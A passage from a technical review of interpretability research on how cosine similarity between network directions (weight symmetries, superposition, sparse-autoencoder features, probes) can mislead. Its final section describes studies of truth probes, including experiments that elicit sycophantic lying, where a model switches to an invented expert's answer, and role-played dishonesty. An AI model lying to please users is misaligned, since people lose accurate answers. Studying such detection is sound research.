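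plus a constant, where X contains all the training inputs. This is exactly the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. In the example with two hidden vectors, it is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network and 2 + 10.5 = 12.5 for the skewed one, so noise would do about three times as much damage. In general, if A stretches the hidden vectors of that network by a factor s along some direction, W₂ has to shrink by the same factor there, and together they contribute s² + 1/s². This is smallest when s = 1. The only matrices that stretch nothing are rotations and reflections, and they preserve every angle.

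The damage from input noise and the accuracy on new data both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every A. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and equally robust to noisy inputs, yet have unrelated geometries.

A nonlinear function between the layers rules out most choices of A, but some freedom remains. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units with no outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits and showed that such changes can remove the task's structure from the network's similarity matrix without affecting its output. When they required only that the predicted digit stay the same for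 every training image, they could make the activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants. The networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units lost accuracy faster than the original when the weights were noisy, as the linear theory would suggest.

The solution that training produces depends partly on how it penalises large weights. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models that recommend items to users and represent each item as a vector. Penalising the product of the model's two weight matrices leaves the cosines between items arbitrary, and one optimal solution makes every item orthogonal to every other. Penalising each matrix separately, which is similar to the weight decay common in deep learning, makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues add that even unique cosines may not be the best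 measure of similarity in meaning.

### How much freedom a transformer has

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, but most other invertible matrices would change it, because each layer normalises the stream before reading from it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, a quantity proportional to the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating a vector before normalising it gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to compress language models.

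The matrix A from the linear example fails this test. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length 1.41, but A turns them into vectors of length 1.95 and 0.45. The normalisation would divide these by different amounts, and no single change to the next layer's weights could correct this on every input. The proofs in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) likewise allow any invertible matrix in a transformer without normalisation, but only orthogonal ones (rotations and reflections) in a transformer with it.

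After dividing by the length, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that an arbitrary rotation leaves the network's function unchanged only if the gains are first folded into the next layer's weights. With the gains left in place, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average coordinate, all the signs must flip together. All of these changes preserve cosines. Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, and no output score moved by more than 0.00013. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved the scores by as much as 106.

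Other parts of a transformer can be changed more freely without altering the function it computes, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes for each component. An attention head sets how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix A and every key by the inverse transpose of A leaves all these dot products unchanged, so the angle between two keys can be almost anything. Many recent models restrict this freedom by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys according to the token's position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the only rotations that still preserve the function are those that turn each pair separately. The restriction does not apply to the value vectors, which carry the information that a head copies.

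| Vectors compared | Changes that leave the output the same | Cosines preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, before normalisation | Rotations and reflections | Yes |
| Normalised stream, after the gains | Rescaling any coordinate, with the next weights adjusted | No |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries or keys, without position rotations | Any invertible matrix | No |
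| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Reordering the units | Yes |

Comparing directions in the residual stream is therefore more reliable than the linear case suggests. Within one model, the kinds of weight rewriting described above cannot change the cosine between two such directions from 0 to 0.9.

The protection does not extend to comparisons between separately trained models. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes a result for a family of models that includes language models. If two models in this family assign the same probabilities to every output, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map connects their final representations. Such a map can change angles. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato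 and colleagues, 2025) proves that there may be no such map if the probabilities are only almost the same. The proof uses models that are almost certain of one answer for each input. In these models, rearranging the answers' vectors, and moving the inputs' vectors to match, hardly affects the probabilities but completely changes which answers have neighbouring vectors.

### Equal computation, unequal variance

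Even when the coordinates are fixed, the features that dominate a network's geometry need not be the ones that matter most to its output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network computed both with perfect accuracy on new data, yet in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

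As a simplified example, suppose that the two features lie along orthogonal directions, that each is either positive or negative, and that the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. Two inputs that agree on the easy feature and disagree on the hard one have a cosine of (10 − 1)/(10 + 1) = 0.82, while two that agree only on the hard feature have a cosine of −0.82. The easy feature therefore looks far more important, although the network computes both equally well.

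Comparisons between networks are misleading in the same way. Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

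Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Nonlinear features can also take several forms that are not linearly related, which spreads their variance over more dimensions. The bias also appears in transformers and generally persists under weight decay. It may affect which directions researchers find, as well as how they compare them, because a sparse autoencoder can omit a low-variance feature with little increase in reconstruction error, even if the output depends heavily on that feature. Interventions only partly solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found.

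The easy feature does affect the output, and the network trained on both features resembles the easy-only network because they share a computation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that geometry is useless. A high similarity score shows that two networks have something in common, but they can still differ greatly in what they do.

Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simple version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, the key is a secret odd number p. A bit m, either 0 or 1, is encrypted as m + 2r + pq, where r and q are random and r is small. Decryption takes the remainder after dividing by p, then the remainder of that after dividing by 2. If p is 1001, then 7012 and 4007 both stand for 1, and 4010 stands for 0. Adding 7012 and 4010 gives 11,022, which decrypts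 to 1, and multiplying them gives 28,118,120, which decrypts to 0. These are the right answers for 1 + 0 and 1 × 0, and these two operations are enough to build any logical circuit.

The distances between the encrypted numbers do not indicate their meaning. The two closest, 4007 and 4010, stand for different bits, while 4007 and 7012 stand for the same one. A system could therefore compute correctly even if an observer could learn nothing from the geometry of its representations. Trained networks probably do not work this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler formats. Adding 3 to 4007 also changes the bit, so a network that had to tolerate noise could hardly rely on such a code.

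### What full similarity guarantees

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This result does not necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, who use both terms differently.

For Almudévar and Ortega, two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are fully similar if each contains all the information about the input X that the other does:

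I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here I is again mutual information. The two representations are functionally similar for a task if the same condition holds with the correct answer Y in place of the input X. When the input determines the answer, two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer, so full similarity guarantees functional similarity on every such task. Functionally similar representations need not be fully similar, because two networks can keep everything a task requires and discard different irrelevant details.

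A second version of the theorem allows for readers that cannot extract all the information. In this version, two representations are fully similar if maps from a chosen family, such as all linear maps, can reconstruct each from the other without loss. If a map s turns Z₁ into Z₂, any classifier that works on Z₂ also works on Z₁ after applying s.

The original network and the skewed one pass this test if it allows all linear maps, because A and A⁻¹ convert each network's hidden vectors into the other's, but they fail if it allows only rotations. Two networks can therefore be fully similar under all linear maps even when the cosine between two directions is 0 in one network and 0.9 between the corresponding directions in the other. "Functional" here refers only to what a suitable classifier could extract from the hidden vectors, which is readout similarity. Changing only W₂ leaves the hidden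 vectors fully similar, although the network then does something else with them.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the relationship between representational similarity and shared function on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition models, none of them transformers. They trained a simple map from one layer to the other and checked whether the rest of the second network still classified images correctly. As representational similarity approached 1, almost all pairs kept at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept that much.

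High but incomplete similarity guarantees much less than complete similarity. Almudévar and Ortega score similarity by the share of one representation's variance that the other can reconstruct. If a second representation preserved everything in the last hidden layer of the network Lampinen and colleagues describe except the hard feature, it would score about 0.95, but no classifier could recover that feature from it.

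## How training places directions, and what neighbours have in common

Rewriting a transformer's weights in these ways cannot change the angle between two directions in its residual stream, so training must set that angle. For dictionary features, the network first learns directions for its concepts, and a sparse autoencoder then learns its own directions to describe the network's activations. Either round of training can place two directions close together because they respond to the same inputs, but also for other reasons.

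### Sharing too few dimensions

A network that holds more features than it has dimensions cannot make them all orthogonal, so an active feature disturbs the readings of others. The standard account of this crowding, superposition, comes from toy models that Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. Each toy model compresses a long list of feature strengths into a shorter hidden vector and then tries to recover the list. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the recovered strength of feature i as

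f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, fᵢ its true strength and bᵢ a learned offset, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. Each active feature adds to the reading of feature i if their directions form an acute angle, and subtracts from it if the angle is obtuse.

Suppose two features must share a single dimension, and the model places one at 1 and the other at −1. If only the first is active, the hidden value is 1, and the recovered strengths are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, which are both right. If both are active, the hidden value is 0 and the model recovers neither. Opposite directions therefore cause no errors for features that never occur together, but they are the worst choice for features that often do. Those are best kept orthogonal or, if there is no room, placed close together, because each then adds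 to the other's reading when the other is likely to be active. In the 2022 toy models, features that occurred together tended to become orthogonal, or close when space was short, and mutually exclusive features tended to become opposite.

When features occur independently, chance largely determines which of them end up as neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares small models that differed only in their random starting points, ten for each setting. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the two tables of cosines between class directions. The correlation averaged 0.17 or 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated. It rose to between 0.25 and 0.47 when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and to between 0.80 and 0.92 when the correlations covered all of them.

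The angles between learned directions depend on the number of hidden dimensions as well as on how often features occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve features whose correlations followed a circle, so that each feature occurred most often with the two beside it. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the learned directions formed the same circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were all orthogonal. Two adjacent features can thus have close directions in a small model and orthogonal directions in a larger one, although they occur together equally often in both.

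Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia, and trained autoencoders to compress these records. With 200 hidden dimensions, the directions for related words formed clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. Part of the reason is that the penalty favours short directions, and exploiting the correlations between words allows shorter directions than filtering out interference, which requires a length of about one for every word.

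The clusters also helped the model recover words. When "December" and "Christmas" appeared in the same record, the interference from "December" helped the model recover "Christmas". The model could hardly recover "Beatles" when it was the only word in a record. In real passages, the model explained more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved the estimate in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". Neighbours in these models tend to occur in the same passages, but their closeness also depends on their group. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal, while the first ten Roman numerals still lay in an ordered arrangement.

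Prieto and colleagues also show that directions can be close without any co-occurrence. They trained a small network to predict where one large American city lies relative to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged the thousand cities by latitude and longitude, and a linear probe could predict the coordinates of cities left out of its training data with an R² of 0.98 (the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect). They call such coordinates value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which indicate only whether something is present. Two cities are close in this network because they have similar coordinates, which the task requires.

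### What the autoencoder adds

Researchers rarely know a language model's true features, so they usually measure the angles between dictionary features instead. The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its training loss penalizes each active feature, which affects the directions the SAE learns.

One result is feature splitting. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which lie close to the original and to one another. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about a million features, had one feature for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. In an earlier example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. These features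 are close because they came from the same broad feature, but each responds to a different part of its inputs.

The penalty can also lead the SAE to merge concepts that the network keeps separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six features could describe them all, but each object would need two active features. With nine features, one for each combination, each object needs only one. If the directions for blue, square and circle are orthogonal and equally long, the combined directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5, far above any chance baseline, even though no object could activate both features.

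Leask and colleagues found signs of such mixtures in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing dictionary to describe each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. These simpler directions explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Two features may be close because they share one piece, which might be a topic or just a first letter.

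A third source of close directions is a curved structure that the SAE has to represent with straight directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, consider a network that represents a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Two dictionary features could span the plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every position, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. A large dictionary is likely to learn many directions around the circle instead. If it learned 36 evenly spaced directions, adjacent ones would be 10 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but each might fire only on its own short arc.

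In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested how SAEs cover such shapes by training them on artificial data that included spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Depending on how many features could be active at once, the SAE gave every point its own feature, used a few shared features as coordinate axes, or did something in between. In real language models, Goodfire found the intermediate case, with features that cover overlapping regions of different sizes. One structure represents temperature, with a feature for cold weather firing at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. A search near the cold-weather feature might miss the extreme-heat feature, even though both describe temperature. Features that serve as coordinate axes could even be orthogonal.

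### Encoders that point elsewhere

All these comparisons use decoder directions, but the encoder direction determines when a feature fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found angles of 24 to 50 degrees between features' encoder and decoder directions across several families of SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports similar figures. For Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.8 (37 degrees), but only about 0.55 (57 degrees) in early layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth.

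Zhang and Wang attribute the gap to sparsity. Activation vectors cluster around a common average direction, so an encoder that pointed that way would fire on almost every input. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the decoder directions they measured were also almost orthogonal to the average, with median angles of 90 to 94 degrees compared with 88 to 93 for encoders.

An encoder direction can also differ from its decoder direction because the encoder has to ignore other features. In the skewed network of the previous section, the vectors for two features were nearly parallel, but the weights that read them were nearly opposite because each set of weights had to be orthogonal to the other feature's vector. An SAE with those two vectors as decoder directions would need the same weights as encoders, which would put each encoder 64 degrees from its own decoder. A real encoder cannot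 be orthogonal to thousands of other decoder directions at once, so its direction should be a compromise between matching its own decoder and ignoring the other features.

The penalty also affects encoders and decoders differently. If two features had the same encoder, they would always fire together, and the SAE could merge them into one feature that writes the sum of both decoder directions, without changing the reconstruction or raising the penalty. But the usual training objective doesn't directly discourage two features from having the same decoder direction and firing at different times, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, encoder similarity averaged only 0.43 for the features that contribute most to total activation and 0.66 for the others.

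### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The neighbourhoods these angles define look meaningful, whatever produces the angles. Templeton and colleagues described three such neighbourhoods in detail, measuring closeness by the cosine between decoder directions.

The features nearest the one for the Golden Gate Bridge represent places in San Francisco such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all at least partly in California, are further away. Features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still.

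One group of features near an immunology feature concerns people with weakened immune systems. In one direction from that group, the features represent particular diseases such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then organ systems involved in immunity. In another direction, they represent microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, and techniques such as vaccination. A group for immunity in a legal or social sense is well separated from the rest.

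The neighbourhood of a feature for inner conflict does not divide cleanly into groups, but its regions still have different themes. Features for balancing tradeoffs lie near features for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lie some distance from both.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the distance between decoder directions roughly tracks how related the concepts are. Their examples support this, but they involve several kinds of relatedness. Alcatraz is in the same city as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the Isle of Skye is related to the bridge only as another tourist attraction. Immunity from prosecution and immunity from measles share little more than a word and a loose idea of protection. A text that activates one feature of such a pair need not activate the other. Templeton and colleagues judged the neighbourhoods by reading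 what the features respond to, and their survey does not measure how often neighbours fire together.

Neighbourhoods can also lack concepts that the model has learned. The 4-million and 34-million dictionaries contained a group of earthquake features in the region around the bridge, but the million-feature dictionary had no similar group. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training text were the most likely to be missing.

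### Do neighbours fire together?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested the link between closeness and firing with statistics. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. For each block of 256 tokens, they recorded which features had fired. They then scored every pair with several measures of co-occurrence, of which the phi coefficient matched the geometry best:

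φ = (m₁₁ m₀₀ − m₁₀ m₀₁) / √(m₁ m₀ n₁ n₀)

Here m₁₁ counts the blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ those in which neither fires, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those in which only the first or only the second fires. In the denominator, m₁ and m₀ count the blocks in which the first feature does and does not fire, and n₁ and n₀ do the same for the second. If two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they would be expected to fire together in 10 by chance, which gives a φ of 0. If they fire together in 50, φ is 0.44.

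Li and colleagues grouped the features by co-occurrence, without using their positions, and called the groups lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. They also grouped the features by cosine similarity alone, and the agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the cosine groups. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

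These figures rule out chance, but they don't show how strong the agreement is, because with 16,000 features even modest agreement would be many standard deviations from zero. The lobes are also very broad, and two features can fire in the same block of 256 tokens without firing on the same word. A comparison in the appendix is more relevant to neighbourhoods. A feature's nearest neighbours by cosine tended to have higher phi coefficients with it than randomly chosen features did, though the difference was smaller in the model's first layer than in the middle one.

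Leask and colleagues found a stronger result when they compared two dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. They paired features across the dictionaries and plotted the cosine between each pair's decoder directions against the similarity of their activations. Above a decoder cosine of 0.5, the two measures agreed with an R² of 0.87. Leask and colleagues cite this agreement to justify using decoder cosine, which takes less computation. In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both features fired strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar next tokens. By contrast, the larger dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" whose nearest counterparts in the smaller one had cosines of only about 0.3.

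Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn the same feature, and those two copies will be close and fire together. But within a single SAE, the sparsity penalty discourages such copies, so close features are more likely to fire at different times.

To measure overlap within dictionaries, Zhang and Wang took pairs of features whose decoder cosine was at least 0.7. They matched each pair with another from the same SAE that fired about as often but had a cosine below 0.3. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each pattern, averaged over SAEs.

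| Where the two features fire | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same positions | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| One mostly within the other's positions | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Partly overlapping positions | 34.9% | 16.7% |
| Almost entirely separate positions | 21.6% | 80.0% |

Close pairs of directions were thirteen times as likely as distant ones to fire at almost the same positions, so a small angle is evidence that two directions respond to similar inputs. But only about a quarter of close pairs did so, and more than a fifth hardly ever fired together.

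Some of the pairs that fire separately are easy to understand. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder cosine is 0.76, but Zhang and Wang found no position in a new set of texts where both fired. In another SAE for the same model, a feature for "the" and one for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of only 0.21. They fired 316 and 57 times and fired together 7 times, although adding either direction to the activations had similar effects on the output in one test. It is unclear how many pairs are related this clearly. When a language model compared the contexts of close pairs that fire at separate positions, it classified 16% as variants of one broader concept, compared with 3% of distant pairs. For more than half of the pairs in each group, it did not have enough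 evidence to judge.

### Different seeds, different neighbours

A neighbourhood also depends on the SAE's random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for encoders and once for decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both cosines were at least 0.7.

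By that standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. SAEs with more features shared a smaller proportion of them, and longer training increased the overlap.

The instability also depends partly on how the SAE is trained. These results come from TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features per token. SAEs trained with the ReLU and activity penalty described earlier were more consistent, and other researchers had found over 90% agreement for GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of that type.

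When two SAEs shared a feature, closeness again indicated similar inputs. Both features in one pair, with a similarity of 0.97, responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often", and both in another, with a similarity of 0.75, responded to percent signs. Features without a match usually had little in common with the nearest feature in the other SAE, but many were easy to interpret on their own. Paulo and Belrose infer that a single SAE misses many interpretable features. A concept's neighbours in one SAE are therefore a sample from a larger set, and training with another seed may produce a different sample.

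### Shapes that random concepts also form

Researchers who interpret the shape formed by a group of directions also need to check whether unrelated concepts would form the same shape. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) proposed that a category such as animals corresponds to a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners are the members of the category. They estimated directions for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models and found arrangements that fit the theory, including orthogonality between certain levels of a hierarchy.

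Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with sets of random, unrelated concepts and got the same kind of solid. In a plane, a fourth point may easily fall inside the triangle formed by the other three, but in thousands of dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the solid formed by a modest number of others, so nearly any such set of points will be the corners of a solid. They also replaced the trained vectors that turn a model's final state into token scores with random ones, which showed the same geometry after the original method's whitening step.

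The control concerns orthogonality and polytopes, which arise automatically in high-dimensional space. High cosines are rare among random directions, so not all geometric structure need be an artefact. But the control shows that a geometric pattern is evidence about a model only if random concepts or untrained weights don't produce it. Real patterns can also have uninteresting causes. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen among the vectors of Gemma 2 2B, and at first found mostly noise. One of the main differences between the vectors was word length, and the parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers removed such distractions.

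### The order of the weekdays

The days of the week pass the random-concept test, and they also have a circular arrangement that a list of neighbours would not show. Engels and colleagues grouped the features of GPT-2 dictionaries by the cosine between their decoder directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors using only its features and plotted the result. One group placed the seven days on a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. The researchers also found the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B. Seven days can go round a circle in 360 orders if we ignore where the circle starts and which way it runs, so chance is a poor explanation. However, the researchers looked at about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, and only the days and months stood out.

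Closeness does not explain the order of the days. Suppose all seven day vectors share a common component that makes up 80% of their squared length, and the rest places them evenly around a circle. If θ is the angle between two days on the circle, their cosine is 0.8 + 0.2 cos θ. This is 0.92 for consecutive days, 0.76 for days two apart and 0.62 for days three apart. If the days are shuffled among the seven positions, each still has two neighbours at 0.92, two at 0.76 and two at 0.62, and a search near Monday still returns the other six days. But turning the circle by one seventh moves every day to the next in the original arrangement, and does not in nearly every shuffled one. Engels and colleagues report evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out answers such as which day comes two days after Friday.

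This structure is visible in a list of pairwise similarities only when the list is read as a whole. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that reordering the features can hide a symmetric arrangement in the table of their dot products, although the geometry stays the same. The paper therefore studies the subspaces that groups of features share, which do not depend on how the features are ordered.

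In 2024, the interpretability researcher Jake Mendel used the circle of weekdays to argue that superposition is an incomplete theory of activation spaces. He imagines explaining an activation space to someone by listing every feature, what it means and when it fires. If superposition were a complete theory, that person could assign the features to any set of nearly orthogonal directions and get an equally useful space. But a space with the weekdays in the wrong places would lose information that the model can use. The list could also include the decoder directions, but Mendel objects that this would explain nothing, because nobody understands what a large table of numbers contains. Li and colleagues cite his argument as one of several suggestions that dictionary directions contain further structure.

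His other evidence is that maps of dictionary features show rich structure and that split features stay near their parents. He also considers that the dictionary features may be by-products. In a space where the distance between two sentences reflects how much their meanings differ, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about blue things and near sentences about boats. An SAE might find features for both groups even though the network worked with positions in the space and had no separate unit for either concept.

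A defender of superposition could add to the list which features occur together, and Prieto and colleagues show that this can work. In their Wikipedia data, January occurred more often with December and February than with August, and an autoencoder trained to compress the data arranged the months in a circle. Each month's position contains information, but co-occurrence and a shortage of dimensions are enough to produce it. The same explanation fails for their map of cities and for networks that learn to add numbers on a circle, because neither the cities nor the numbers are correlated in the data. Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether features that lie close together in a structure are also active together.

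## When two probes read the same information

The plain cosine can be especially misleading when the two directions are probes. Suppose activation vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, an angle of 143 degrees, so they look almost opposite. But inputs typically lie about 10 from the average along the first dimension and only about 1 along the second, so the first dimension largely determines both scores. The input (10, 1) gets scores of 13 and 7, and (−10, 1) gets −7 and −13. If the data follow a normal distribution around zero and each probe labels inputs by the sign of its score, the probes agree on 81% of inputs. With equal variances, they would agree on only 20%.

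The covariance-weighted cosine, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, corrects the error:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, the formula gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. Rescaling the data gives the same result. Dividing the first coordinate of every activation vector by 10 gives both dimensions a variance of 1. To keep the scores the same, the probes' first weights must be 10 times as large, so the probes become (10, 3) and (10, −3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.83. The whitened distances used in neuroscience divide by a covariance instead of multiplying by it, because they compare activations rather than probe weights.

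Two probes can also have a high plain cosine but disagree on most inputs. The probes (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a plain cosine of 0.8, but if the input variances along the two axes are 1 and 100, their weighted cosine is −0.83 and they disagree on 81% of inputs.

### Truth probes that look unrelated

Researchers train truth probes partly to detect when a model says something false, and these probes are far more useful if they also work on topics outside their training data. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer was correct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen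 correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred well among three datasets of factual questions but much worse between most other pairs of datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. That description is loose, because 0.5 is about thirty standard deviations above the average for random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, but with a correlation of 0.59, cosine explained only about a third of the variance in transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 for correctness directions from three benchmarks in two small models, and partial alignment in a third model.

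Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, and found that the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This low overlap does not by itself show that the probes read different information. If two coordinates rise and fall together, a sparse probe needs only one of them, so probes trained on different data might choose different coordinates and still give almost the same scores.

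Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, made a similar comparison using the weighted cosine. They trained probes on true and false claims of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (facts within a story) and ethical. They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again after an invented expert gave an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer, and paired each lie with a case in which the expert gave the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

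In Llama 3.3 70B, every probe reached an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. The probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth also worked on one another's data, with the definitional probe reaching 0.99 on empirical statements. But these five probes reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score that far below chance (0.5) means the probe was using some of the same information with the sign reversed, as one might expect after training that treated true statements as lies.

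The weighted cosine between two probes, computed with the covariance of the test data, predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98 in a linear fit, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred well and some that did not.

Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the many dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. The data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Weights on the other dimensions have almost no effect on the scores, so training leaves them largely arbitrary, but the plain cosine counts them in full. For example, if two probes share a component of length 1 in the dimensions that vary, and each has an unrelated component of length 3 in the rest, their plain cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the variance in the remaining dimensions is a thousandth as large, the weighted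 cosine is 0.99.

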